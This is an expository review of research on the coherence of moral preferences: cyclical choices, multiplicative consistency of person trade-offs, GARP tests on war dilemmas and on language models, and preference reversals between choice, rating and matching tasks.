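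Defenders of transitivity can reject one of the steps, or accept that the headache is worse after all. John Broome argues that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean, as it is for "taller than". In the more practical "money pump" argument, someone with cyclical preferences pays a little for each swap to an option they prefer and ends up where they started, with less money. This shows that acting on a cycle can lose money, but doesn't settle whether the moral judgments in it are false.

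The economist Robin Hanson replied to Temkin in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that moral intuitions are so noisy, they would produce about as many cycles as we see even if moral truth were transitive. Since most of our intuitions do form rankings, he thinks error best explains any particular exception. He compares this to reports of alien spaceships. If one sky-watcher in a million reports a spaceship by mistake, such reports could not reveal a real spaceship that only one in a billion sees.

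Hanson's argument from noise works well against a raw count of cycles, because an error rate of 0.10 per choice is enough to produce cycles in 9% of triples. It works less well against cycles that people repeat, which random errors seldom produce. Hanson could answer that a repeated cycle may come from a shared bias, such as a poor grasp of very long durations, which asking again would not remove. He would then need evidence of that bias, because the argument would no longer rest on noise. The low rate of cycles among ordinary options is also weak evidence about Temkin's examples, which use options chosen for their unusual structure.

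If a participant repeatedly chooses in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, researchers can show them the three choices together and ask whether they want to change one. Researchers can do this without first deciding whether the cycle is a mistake. A participant who declines and gives a reason has not been careless, but anyone building a priority score still has to decide how to handle the answers.

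### When nobody wants to choose

Some cycles come from people who had no preference to report. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where nothing the person cares about favours either option, from conflict, where strong considerations favour both. They examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney choices. Eighteen people showed signs of indecision, including 8 who did so on at least two choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, so some of the 18 may only have been thinking aloud. Others were plainly torn. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," about having to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20.

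Forced choices can produce cycles when a participant can't decide between two options. Suppose a participant can't decide between Patient A and Patient B. Patient A+ is just like A but would gain one more year of life, so the participant prefers A+ to A. The extra year doesn't settle the conflict with B, however, so they can't decide between A+ and B either. If they have to choose and pick at random, a quarter of the time they will complete a cycle by choosing A over B and B over A+. This participant made no error and had a sound preference for A+ over A, yet they produce cycles as often as someone who picks at random in all three comparisons.

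Undecided people may not pick at random when they are forced to choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin, and 60 others had to choose a patient. If undecided people picked at random when forced, splitting the first group's coin flips evenly between the two patients should have given the same totals in both groups. The researchers rejected that hypothesis. Forced answers can therefore lean towards one patient for reasons the person would not endorse as a moral view, and adding participants will not remove this bias.

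Coherent views can also produce a cycle when respondents care about how the whole system treats people, for example whether older patients get a fair share of the kidneys. Their preference in one case then depends on what happens in the others, which they can't see from a single item. Flanigan and Si show that such priorities can create cycles in pairwise answers, even if each priority gives a consistent ranking of complete allocation rules.

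Letting participants say that they are undecided helps with conflict and indifference, and in Flanigan and Si's simulations it also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's weights. But a single "equal" button can make a hard choice look like a violation of transitivity. The participant above would press it for A against B and for A+ against B. Researchers who read it as "exactly as good" would conclude that A and A+ are equally good, which the participant denies. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't decide" avoid this problem.

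## Quantitative tradeoffs: whether the weights fit together

Two people can agree that blindness is worse than losing sight in one eye and still disagree about what a hospital should do, because one thinks blindness is twice as bad and the other thinks it is fifty times as bad. A priority score depends on these amounts as well as the order, and a person's amounts can conflict with each other even if their ranking is transitive.

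Fitting a model to someone's choices will not reveal such conflicts. The Bradley–Terry model gives each feature of a kidney patient one weight, so the exchange rates between features always multiply correctly, even when the person's answers are erratic. To find conflicts, researchers have to ask for several exchange rates separately, or vary what people must give up for each choice, and check whether the answers are consistent.

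### Multiplying exchange rates

Suppose a participant says that curing one person who is blind and deaf (A) does as much good as curing four people who are blind (B), and that curing one blind person does as much good as curing three people who are blind in one eye (C). One A should then be worth twelve C. When the researcher asks for that rate directly, the participant says six. The size of the conflict is

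gap = log₁₀ [ (B per A) × (C per B) / (C per A) ]

which here is log₁₀(12/6), or 0.30. A gap of zero means that the three rates fit together. The logarithm makes an answer of 6 and an answer of 24 count as equally far from 12, in opposite directions.

Chance alone produces gaps between the direct answer and the predicted one. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale (a factor of about 1.26), the gap averages zero but its typical size is 0.14, a factor of about 1.4. The average can be much smaller than the typical size because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers should therefore use the size of the gap to score individuals and the average gap to check for a shared bias.

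Participants can get a small gap without thinking. Someone who answers "half as bad" to every comparison has a gap of 0.30, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half. Someone who says that all conditions are equally bad has a gap of zero. The check also misses any distortion that raises every rate to the same power. If a participant's real rates are 4, 3 and 12 but they report the square roots (2, 1.73 and 3.46), the reported rates are still consistent, because 2 × 1.73 = 3.46, though a health service that used them would badly undervalue curing A.

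### Person trade-offs

Health economists often elicit exchange rates with the person trade-off, which asks how many people with one condition a programme would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another. The World Bank has used the method to compare the burden of different diseases. The multiplication check can be applied directly to the answers, and they usually fail it.

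Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked 20 people, mostly students, to compare how bad health conditions were, both directly and through person trade-offs. In the direct comparisons, participants on average judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as blindness, and blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct comparison of those two conditions gave 0.106, more than four times as high. The person trade-offs were inconsistent in the same direction.

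*Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments* (Baron and Ubel, 2002) found a smaller gap in a web survey of 114 people. The gap averaged 0.18, which means that a fraction participants stated directly was about 1.5 times the product of the other two. A second experiment with 68 people found the same bias. In the first experiment, Baron and Ubel excluded three people who answered either 100 or 50 to every item. Anyone who always answered 100, meaning "equally large", would have passed the multiplication check perfectly.

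*Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which master's students compared four chronic health states and a fatal one in all ten possible pairs. The researchers kept the 39 of 44 students who were willing to trade and ranked the states consistently. None of the 39 met even a minimum requirement for multiplicative transitivity, the rule that the tradeoff between A and C should equal the tradeoff between A and B times the tradeoff between B and C. The results were no better when the states were similar in severity, when death was left out, or, for the 22 students who answered a second questionnaire, when the reference group was raised from 10 people to 100.

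The failure also occurs outside student samples and health states. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, interviewed 130 York residents, broadly representative in age and sex. Participants ranked five age groups by who should get five extra years of life, then made person trade-offs between their first, third and fifth choices. In one version, they said on average that saving 100 people from their fifth-ranked group was as good as saving 59 from their third, and that saving 100 from their third was as good as saving 52 from their first. Together, these answers imply that saving 100 people from the fifth group is as good as saving 31 from the first, but when participants compared those two groups directly, their average answer was 43.

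Dolan and Tsuchiya found that the rates fitted together on average once they dropped everyone whose answers broke the order of their own ranking, between 10% and 41% of participants depending on the version. But dropping these people was bound to improve the average, because it removed gaps in one direction only. A participant broke the order by giving a direct fraction at least as large as one of the two intermediate fractions. Since no fraction could exceed one, that direct fraction could never be smaller than the product of the intermediate two. In three of the four versions, about three quarters of the remaining participants still gave a direct fraction that was too large.

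### Fairness or blurred numbers

A participant may refuse to trade people off by severity because they think every patient deserves an equal chance of treatment. That would push all the rates towards one and could make them conflict. If fairness were the main cause, the conflict should shrink when researchers ask only how bad the conditions are, with no patients to choose between. But Baron and Ubel found gaps of similar size for both kinds of question. Dropping the "equal" answers left the average gap at 0.20, no smaller than before.

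Both teams think a more likely cause is that people distinguish too little between large and small ratios and give answers towards the middle of whatever scale they see. Dolan and Tsuchiya also suggest that people respond to the number of patients who lose out as well as to the ratio. In their study, the direct answers exceeded the predicted ones by more when the questions started from 1,000 people than when they started from 100.

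Equal treatment matters more for additivity, a stricter check that also detects uniformly shrunken rates. If going blind covers 30% of the distance from normal health to being blind and deaf, then going deaf as well must cover the other 70%. In Baron and Ubel's first experiment, the two parts added up to 128% of the whole on average, but only 111% without the "equal" answers. Participants gave those answers most often when both options involved saving a life, as if saving a life counted the same whatever the person's health.

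Some health economists defend that pattern, arguing that person trade-offs measure what society values, which need not add up the way one patient's welfare does. Baron and Ubel reply with an example. Suppose a participant judges that saving ten people but leaving them blind is as good as saving ten with full sight, and that curing ten blind people is half as good. If saving one person with full sight is worth one unit, then saving ten people who are left blind and immediately curing them is worth 15 units, more than saving 14 people with full sight. The participant would let four people die so that the treatment could be done in two steps. Anyone who holds that all lives have an equal claim can still reject the addition, but must then justify the choice to those four people.

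Participants rarely object when researchers point out such conflicts. In a second experiment by Baron and colleagues, an interviewer showed 22 people where their rates failed to multiply and asked whether they could make the rates consistent while still answering honestly. Nearly all accepted consistency as a goal. The average size of the gap fell by more than half for person trade-offs and by about three quarters for ratings on a scale. The two methods also agreed slightly better afterwards, but this seemed to come from another part of the training, which lowered ratings that had been too high. In a third experiment, with 60 students, training on one method partly carried over to another.

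### Choices that no set of weights allows

Multiplying exchange rates assumes that they stay fixed, but a thoughtful person's rates may change with the amounts involved. For example, they might accept more soldiers' deaths to spare the first civilians than to spare the last. Economists have a test that allows for this. It uses people's choices instead of their stated rates, and checks whether any stable set of values, including one with shifting rates, could have produced those choices.

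Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, brought this test to moral judgment with a dilemma about ending a war. Country A is certain to win. If it bombs the other side's cities, civilians die but the war ends sooner, which saves soldiers in both armies. Participants choose how far to go, and the terms change from one scenario to the next. Let c be the civilians spared and s the soldiers saved, in millions:

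Scenario 1: s = 6 − 2c

Scenario 2: s = 5 − 1.25c

Suppose a participant spares 2 million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers in scenario 1, written (2, 2), and chooses (0.8, 4) in scenario 2. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but together they conflict:

- In scenario 1, the participant could have had (0.8, 4.4), which is better than (0.8, 4) because it saves 400,000 more soldiers. By choosing (2, 2) instead, they showed that they think (2, 2) is better than (0.8, 4).
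- In scenario 2, the participant could have had (2, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2). By choosing (0.8, 4) instead, they showed that they think (0.8, 4) is better than (2, 2).

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. If a person's choices show that x is at least as good as y, no other choice may show that y is strictly better than x. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices between amounts pass this test if and only if they maximise some utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The test's one moral assumption is that saving more people of either kind is always better when nobody else loses by it.

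### Afriat's efficiency index

A single contradiction, however small, is enough to fail GARP. Afriat's efficiency index measures the severity of the failure by how much slack would remove the contradictions. Scenario 1 can be written as 2c + s = 6, where the budget is six million and sparing a civilian means giving up two soldiers. The option (0.8, 4) would have used 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 million, or 93% of the budget. In scenario 2, where the budget is five million, (2, 2) would have used 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 million, or 90%.

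To compute the index, we count one option as beating another only if the losing option would have used no more than a share e of the budget. The index is the highest value of e below which no contradiction remains. The comparison from scenario 1 no longer counts once e falls below 0.93, and the other comparison cannot produce a contradiction alone, so the index is 0.93. The participant behaved as if willing to waste up to 7% of the budget, or 400,000 soldiers' lives.

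Someone who picked a random point on each line would score 0.99 on average, so an index of 0.93 is lower than random answers would typically produce. Random answers contradict each other only 19% of the time, because a contradiction requires both choices to fall on the wrong side of the point where the lines cross. The worst possible pair of answers still scores 0.83. The index therefore means little until researchers have simulated random answers to the same scenarios, and a useful test needs many lines that cross.

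### Twenty-one wars, twice

Guzmán and colleagues used 21 scenarios in which between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers could be saved for each civilian killed. They rounded the options to whole millions, which left two to seven options per scenario. The 1,745 participants, American adults recruited online, answered every scenario in two frames. Everyone saw a frame in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were unwilling draftees. In the other frame, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

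The researchers counted each participant's GARP violations, which could number up to 152 in a frame. In the frame that everyone saw, 71% of participants had no violations, compared with 77–78% in the other two. The table compares results for the first frame with those of benchmark responders. The last two rows follow from the scenarios, and the others come from the study.

| Responder | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
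|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between the extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Answers at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Reacts to incentives, otherwise random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Extreme answers plus random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |
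| Always spares every civilian | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the middle option | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of violations is a poor measure of the number of mistakes, much as the number of cycles was for rankings. In an example from the study's appendix, three answers create one cycle linking five outcomes, which counts as 15 violations. Among the simulated responders who made exactly one mistake, more than a third had no violations and a tenth had 15 or more.

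The researchers also checked whether judgments changed in a sensible direction between frames. They assumed that people who took part in the war willingly should bear at least as much of the harm as those who did not. 69% of study participants never broke this rule, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated responders who only reacted to incentives. A function fitted to the average answers put a weight of 0.61 on civilians and 0.39 on soldiers when neither group was willing. The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when they had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Because the function was fitted to averages, these weights may not match any individual's.

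### The people who compromised

Someone who spares every civilian in every scenario cannot violate GARP. In the two scenarios above, they would choose (3, 0) and (4, 0). The second is better, but it was not available in scenario 1, so choosing (3, 0) there does not contradict the other choice. The same is true of someone who always saves every soldier. In Guzmán and colleagues' study, 367 participants each gave the same extreme answer 42 times, and their perfect scores provide no evidence that they weighed civilians against soldiers.

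Switching between extremes can also be consistent. A participant who values one civilian as much as two soldiers will bomb when each civilian death saves more than two soldiers and refuse when it saves fewer. This participant will commit no violations as long as they apply the threshold reliably.

People who chose intermediate options provide the best test of consistency, because they had many more ways to contradict themselves. About 71% of participants compromised in at least one frame, and most did so too often for slips to explain it. They chose intermediate options 58% of the time when these were available. Between 58% and 64% of them had no violations, depending on the frame. Avoiding violations was hardest for people who made six or seven compromises, since random responders with that many had a median of 63 violations. But about 90% of these participants had seven or fewer violations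 in the first frame, compared with 27% of the simulated responders who added random compromises to extreme answers.

An inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that none can. The rule is to choose the middle option or, if two options are equally near the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. In all 21 scenarios, this selects the outcome with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, with ties going to the soldiers, so the choices never conflict. A participant could follow the rule without reading anything about the war. The rule cannot explain most of the results. It compromises in all 15 scenarios that allow a compromise, whereas participants who compromised in some of these often chose an extreme in others. In the other six scenarios, which offer only the extremes, it always saves the soldiers, whereas participants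 did so more often when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Researchers should still count the people whose answers fit the rule before treating consistent compromises as a sign of careful weighing.

The score also depends on whether researchers describe outcomes as deaths or as lives saved. Participants saw numbers of deaths, which the researchers converted into lives saved. Suppose someone chooses 1.5 million civilian and 3 million soldier deaths in scenario 1, then 3 million civilian and 1.25 million soldier deaths in scenario 2. In millions of lives saved, these choices are (1.5, 3) and (1, 3.75), which violate GARP. In deaths, they do not conflict, because scenario 2 offered nothing as good as the first outcome. The results differ because the number of civilians at stake changes between scenarios. A participant who thinks in terms of deaths could therefore be perfectly consistent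 and still violate GARP when scored on lives saved.

### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues concluded that people have a mental system that weighs conflicting moral values and picks the best available balance. They presented this as a challenge to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming people competes with reasoning about costs and benefits. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested in 2012 that nothing can outweigh this alarm. If so, people should switch between extremes and never choose a compromise.

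In *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny...* (2023), Greene replied mainly that the theory leaves room for compromises. He also argued that it allows judgments to respond to incentives, and cited earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional reactions with judgments about consequences. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, who conducted the war study, answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that their central point was that the compromises fit together, not that they exist, and that this fit needs explaining. They argued that responding to incentives does not make compromises fit together, and that the work Greene cited tested only extreme options and offers no mechanism for finding the best one.

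The finding that compromises are common counts against absolute demands, at least in this dilemma. The evidence against a more flexible dual-process theory is weaker. The simulated responders who reacted to incentives took each answer from a randomly chosen participant, so one responder could combine the views of someone who would never bomb a city with those of someone who always would. Having fewer violations than these responders' median of 45 shows that a person leans steadily in some direction. A contest between emotion and reasoning might also produce a steady lean, if the strength of each stayed constant within a person. To find out, someone would have to state the theory precisely enough to simulate it. Greene wrote in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

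A value-elicitation study can use GARP without settling this dispute. Passing GARP shows that a person's choices could have come from one set of values, whatever process produced those choices.

### An early test on language models

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a version of GARP to 39 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced. Each model answered the same five moral questions in 161 rounds. One question was whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each round, the model chose one of 100 combinations of answers, and the rate at which it could trade agreement with one question against agreement with another varied between rounds.

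The 100 combinations were selected at random, so the list might not include the one that a model with stable values would prefer. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency index with those of simulated responders who chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random responders, whereas about two would be expected to do so by chance. Even those seven were not fully consistent with GARP.

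For each of the seven models, the answers that best fitted its choices lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5, close to the neutral midpoint. A model that chose the most neutral combination on each list would appear to have stable moral preferences, as would a person who always clicks the middle option in the war dilemma. Wasson and colleagues later tested newer models on rankings, so those tests do not show whether the newer models' tradeoffs between amounts fit together any better.

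## Preference reversals between ways of asking

A preference reversal occurs when a participant favours different options depending on how the question is asked. For example, their choices can favour Patient A while their exchange rates favour Patient B, even if the choices fit a ranking and the exchange rates multiply correctly. To look for reversals, researchers ask about the same two options in at least two ways, usually choice, rating or matching. In matching, participants fill in a missing number that makes the two options equally good.

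An answer to a matching question implies a preference. Suppose Patient A would gain 20 years of life from a kidney, but the researchers leave that figure blank and ask how many years would give A and Patient B an equal claim. A participant who answers 12 implies that A should get the kidney, because A would actually gain more than 12 years. The person trade-off is a matching task in which the missing figure is a number of patients.

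Researchers can also vary how many options participants see at once. In joint evaluation, participants see two options side by side. In separate evaluation, each participant sees only one of them, and in sequential evaluation, each participant sees one after the other.

### Gambles that people choose but price lower

The test comes from research on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of gambles with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble.

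Students chose the safer gamble 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. In 42.5% of all cases, a student chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in 3% of cases. The pattern persisted when 14 other students received long individual instructions and played for real money, with reversal rates of 32% in the expected direction and 5% in the other.

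Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, but not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

### Prominence and evaluability

Prominence, one of two explanations that have since become standard, is the idea that the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) introduced it. In an earlier experiment by Slovic, people filled in how many home runs would make one baseball player as valuable as another with a different batting average. When they later chose between two players they had made equal, they mostly took the one with the better batting average. That attribute gave them an easy reason for their choice.

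Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found the same pattern in medical aid. Between 88% and 95% of participants valued male and female patients equally in the matching task, but when they later had to choose between the projects they had matched, over 80% helped the women. This isn't quite a reversal, because someone who values both groups equally still has to choose one and may use the patients' sex as a tiebreaker.

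Evaluability, or how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison, explains differences between joint and separate evaluation. Few people know whether a 48% survival rate is good for a given cancer, but everyone knows painful mouth sores are bad. The sores therefore dominate when people judge a treatment alone, but people give the survival rate more weight when they can compare it with another treatment's.

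Prominence is hard to test in ethics because researchers have to know beforehand which attribute people consider more important. When a treatment trades survival against suffering, people might consider either one more important. One rival account comes from Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), who found that judgments of gambles did not fit the theory of Tversky and colleagues. They argued that the way of asking changes how people combine the attributes, not just how much weight each one gets.

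### Killings and cancer treatments

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants in total. Two of the studies, one on evaluation modes and one on matching, tested the same people in more than one way. A conference poster about the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), describes six pairs of killings, each with a direct, violent one that saves 100 people and an indirect one that saves five.

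Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked participants which of two programmes for a fictional cancer was more ethical to fund. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients and the other relieved a symptom such as chest pain or depression. Lemli and Landy report 500 participants across their three studies, but the samples they analysed add up to 413.

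The table shows how often answers favoured the option that saves more lives. Choice and rating gave similar results in both projects, so the researchers combined them in the within-person studies.

| Study | People | Design | Matching | Choice or rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landy and colleagues, choice | 97 | Different groups | 92% | 60% |
| Landy and colleagues, rating | 93 | Different groups | 93% | 53% |
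| Landy and colleagues, both | 134 | Same people, about two weeks apart | 86% | 53% |
| Lemli and Landy, both | 149 | Different groups | 85% | 60% |
| Lemli and Landy, both | 138 | Same people, at least 13 days apart | 59% | 44% |

The effect does not depend on asking which killing is more "right". In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) asked 115 people how strongly they believed that each killing was forbidden, permissible or required, and the preference between the two killings again reversed when the mode changed.

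Joint evaluation can remove or create a preference without clearly reversing one. In an experiment with 305 people, participants who each saw only one kind of killing gave indirect killing an average rating of 1.32 and direct killing 0.13. Participants who saw both rated them 0.50 and 0.59. The gap between the two ratings changed significantly, but the new preference for direct killing was only 0.09 points, so the clearest effect was to remove the preference for indirect killing. In Lemli and Landy's third study, which put 126 people in either joint or sequential evaluation, joint evaluation created a preference. People who saw the treatments one after another rated them about equally, while people who saw them side by side preferred the one that saved more lives by about 1.1 points on a nine-point scale.

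Lemli and Landy used pretests to find symptoms and survival rates that would pull judgments in opposite directions, so these rates do not show how common reversals are in ordinary moral questions. Their first study also excluded 102 of its 251 recruits for failing a comprehension check. If the researchers assigned people to groups as planned, the check removed more than half of the matching group but only about three in ten of the others. People who cope well with a matching question may also care more about survival rates however they are asked, so the exclusions may have made the groups differ. The within-person study avoids this problem, and its gap is smaller (15 percentage points against 25), but it also used a different kind of sample (students).

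### How much noise alone can explain

Errors produce reversals in the same way as they produce flips, except that the two modes may have different error rates. With an error rate of r in choice and s in matching, noise alone gives

P(reversal) = r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)

With error rates of 0.10 in choice and 0.20 in matching, 26% of pairs will show a reversal even if the way of asking doesn't change anyone's view.

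To find out whether the mode matters, researchers usually compare the two directions. Let p be the share of people who truly favour Patient A. Noise alone then produces this difference:

P(choose A, match B) − P(choose B, match A) = (2p − 1)(s − r)

Reversals in the two directions are equally common if opinion is evenly split or if both modes are equally noisy. Otherwise, noise can make one direction more common. If 80% of people favour A and the error rates are again 0.10 and 0.20, then 16% of pairs will reverse in one direction and 10% in the other. A researcher who expected equal numbers would mistake the difference for an effect of the mode.

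Random errors at steady rates can pull support for an option towards 50% but cannot push it past. In Lemli and Landy's within-person study, support for the life-saving programme was 59% in one mode and 44% in the other, both more than two standard errors from 50%, so such errors cannot explain the reversal.

In Landy and colleagues' within-person study, both figures (86% and 53%) are above 50%, so noise could in principle explain the gap. But the error rate in choice and rating would have to be about 46%, which is close to answering at random. If participants had tossed a coin for each of the six pairs, the standard deviation of their individual scores would have been about 20 percentage points. Among those who made choices, it was 30, so people did differ in their views, and the way they were asked must have mattered.

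### Scoring an individual

Lemli and Landy gave each participant a point for every reversal in the expected direction and subtracted one for every reversal in the opposite direction. The total measures bias well but consistency poorly, because someone with four reversals each way scores zero, the same as someone with none. A person who answers at random also scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of about two points over nine pairs, so one can infer almost nothing about an individual from a score of two.

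The total number of reversals was much higher than the net figure. Across eight of the nine pairs, an average of 29% of participants reversed in the expected direction and 16% in the other. The ninth pair is excluded because its published shares add up to 111% rather than 100%. The modes therefore disagreed on about 45% of judgments and agreed on 55%, compared with the roughly 49% agreement expected if people's answers in one mode were unrelated to their answers in the other.

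Researchers need repeated items to tell how much of the 45% came from error. If participants answer some pairs twice in each mode, researchers can use the formula for separating changes of mind from slips, replacing the flip rates before and after reflection with those in choice and matching. If those rates are 18% and 32%, the underlying views differ between modes on about 40% of judgments. If both rates are 40%, the views differ on 25%. The repeats need to be as far apart in time as the answers compared between modes, or ordinary changes of mind over two weeks will look like effects of the mode. In a simple design, participants choose and match in one session and do both again two weeks later. With enough participants, researchers could instead fit a true-and-error model to the full patterns of answers.

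Studies that give each mode to a different group cannot score individuals' consistency, because nobody answers in both modes. They can show that the mode matters, but, as with wording effects, the gap between the groups gives only a lower bound on the share of judgments that would reverse.

### A careless answer that looks like a reversal

Matching also has a weakness that random error does not capture. A responder might fill in every blank by copying the number shown for the other option. In Landy and colleagues' pairs, when the blank is for the direct killing, this responder writes that it would have to save five people to be as good as an indirect killing that saves five. The direct killing saves 100 in the other tasks, so the researchers would record a preference for it. They would record the same preference when the blank is for the indirect killing, because the responder writes that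 it would have to save 100 and it saves only five.

The copier's matching answers therefore favour the option that saves more lives on every pair. If the copier then chooses at random, half of the pairs will reverse in the expected direction and none in the other, so carelessness would look like a strong, systematic reversal. Someone who thinks that only the number of lives matters would give the same matching answers for a good reason, but would also choose the option that saves more lives every time.

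Researchers can tell the two apart by reporting how many answers copy the visible number and how those people chose. They can also include a pair for which copying would be absurd, such as curing a cold and preventing a death. Even a participant who reads carefully may give an answer too close to the number on the page, as people seem to do in person trade-offs. In the killing dilemmas, a participant who writes 50 demands ten times as many lives to justify the direct killing, but still counts as favouring it.

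### Constructed values or different questions

Lemli and Landy conclude that people construct at least some of their moral judgments while answering, as many psychologists have concluded from studies of gambles. On this view, the participant had no ready answer about how to weigh chest pain against survival. They worked one out from whatever the task made easy to use, so a different task led them to a different answer. If they had come with a fixed exchange rate between the two, the way of asking should have made little difference.

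Some of the people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment described judging gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. One explained that a gamble's worth changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". Another said that choosing and pricing relied on two different models, neither quite accurate, and did not want to change either.

The rival view is that people answer a different question in each mode, so their answers need not conflict. A shopper can think one watch is worth more money and still prefer to wear another. Lemli and Landy argue that this defence fails for their items, because participants judge which programme is more ethical in every task. Their argument is convincing for choice and matching. If 12 extra years for Patient A would make the two patients' claims equal, and more years strengthen a claim, then 20 years must make Patient A's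 claim stronger.

It is less convincing for separate ratings. A parent may describe a child as tall and an adult as short without thinking that the child is taller. Similarly, people who see only the direct killing probably compare it with doing nothing or with other violent acts, and people who see only the indirect killing make other comparisons, so neither group has said which killing is worse.

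Some questions also contain assumptions. In another experiment on the poster, 100 people judged whether it would be right to kill one person directly to save 50, or said how many lives it would take to make the killing right. On average, participants approved in 4.0 of six scenarios when asked the first question, while their answers to the second implied approval in 5.6. The second question assumes that some number would be enough. Unless the form allows "never", someone who rejects that assumption has to write a huge number or answer as if they accepted it.

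Constructed answers can still be systematic. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 184 people choose between two gambles eight times and value each gamble four times. Based on their median values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. When the researchers instead inferred each gamble's value from repeated choices between it and sums of money, 12 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other.

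People's answers were consistent within each way of asking. People who put a high value on one risky gamble also put a high value on a similar one, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the stated value of a risky gamble and the value implied by the same person's choices was only 0.17. A value-elicitation study could therefore get very stable answers when it repeats one way of asking, even if those answers depend heavily on the way of asking.

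### Whether one mode deserves priority

Joint evaluation, in which people consider cases together, is usually preferred because it gives them more information and lets them notice conflicts. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) tested it with two trolley cases. When people see the cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley towards one person but not of dropping someone in front of it. When participants considered both cases together, they tended to treat them alike, but some approved of both acts and others rejected both. Joint evaluation made people more consistent, but it may also have increased disagreement between them.

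Presenting cases side by side does not affect everyone equally. In an experiment with 336 people, Lombrozo (2009) found that only participants with consequentialist commitments, who judge acts by their results, moderated their judgments when they saw contrasting trolley cases together. A researcher who treats joint answers as the true ones may therefore be favouring a way of thinking that suits some moral theories better than others. Someone who believes that using a person as a means is wrong has a principled reason to judge the two cases differently, even when they appear together.

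Choice tasks resemble the decision a hospital faces with one kidney and two patients, but the share of people who choose an option does not show how strongly they prefer it. Matching tasks give the exchange rates that a priority score needs, but people find these tasks difficult. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either choices or valuations people's true preferences, and the moral studies do not settle the question either.

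How the answers will be used is a better reason to prefer one way of asking. A committee that must rank patients against each other should rely more on judgments made with both patients in view, but a clinic deciding whether a single treatment is acceptable has less reason to. If the two ways of asking lead to different weights, researchers can report the range and check whether any decision depends on it. They don't need to settle which way is right for a decision that is the same under both sets of weights.

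### How the score can mislead

The easiest way to avoid finding preference reversals is to ask about values in only one way. Such a study cannot detect reversals, so it provides little support for a claim that people's values are coherent. Researchers can also avoid finding reversals by choosing pairs of options that are too unequal. For example, almost everyone will favour a treatment that saves 90% of patients over one that saves 10% and relieves eczema, however they are asked.

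Crude rules pass this test too, since someone who looks only at the number of lives will choose, rate and match in perfect agreement.

Participants can also align their answers if they see or remember the earlier ones, which is why Lemli and Landy left at least 13 days between sessions. An AI assistant that displays a participant's choices during the matching task, or works out which number fits those choices, could remove every reversal without the participant reflecting at all.

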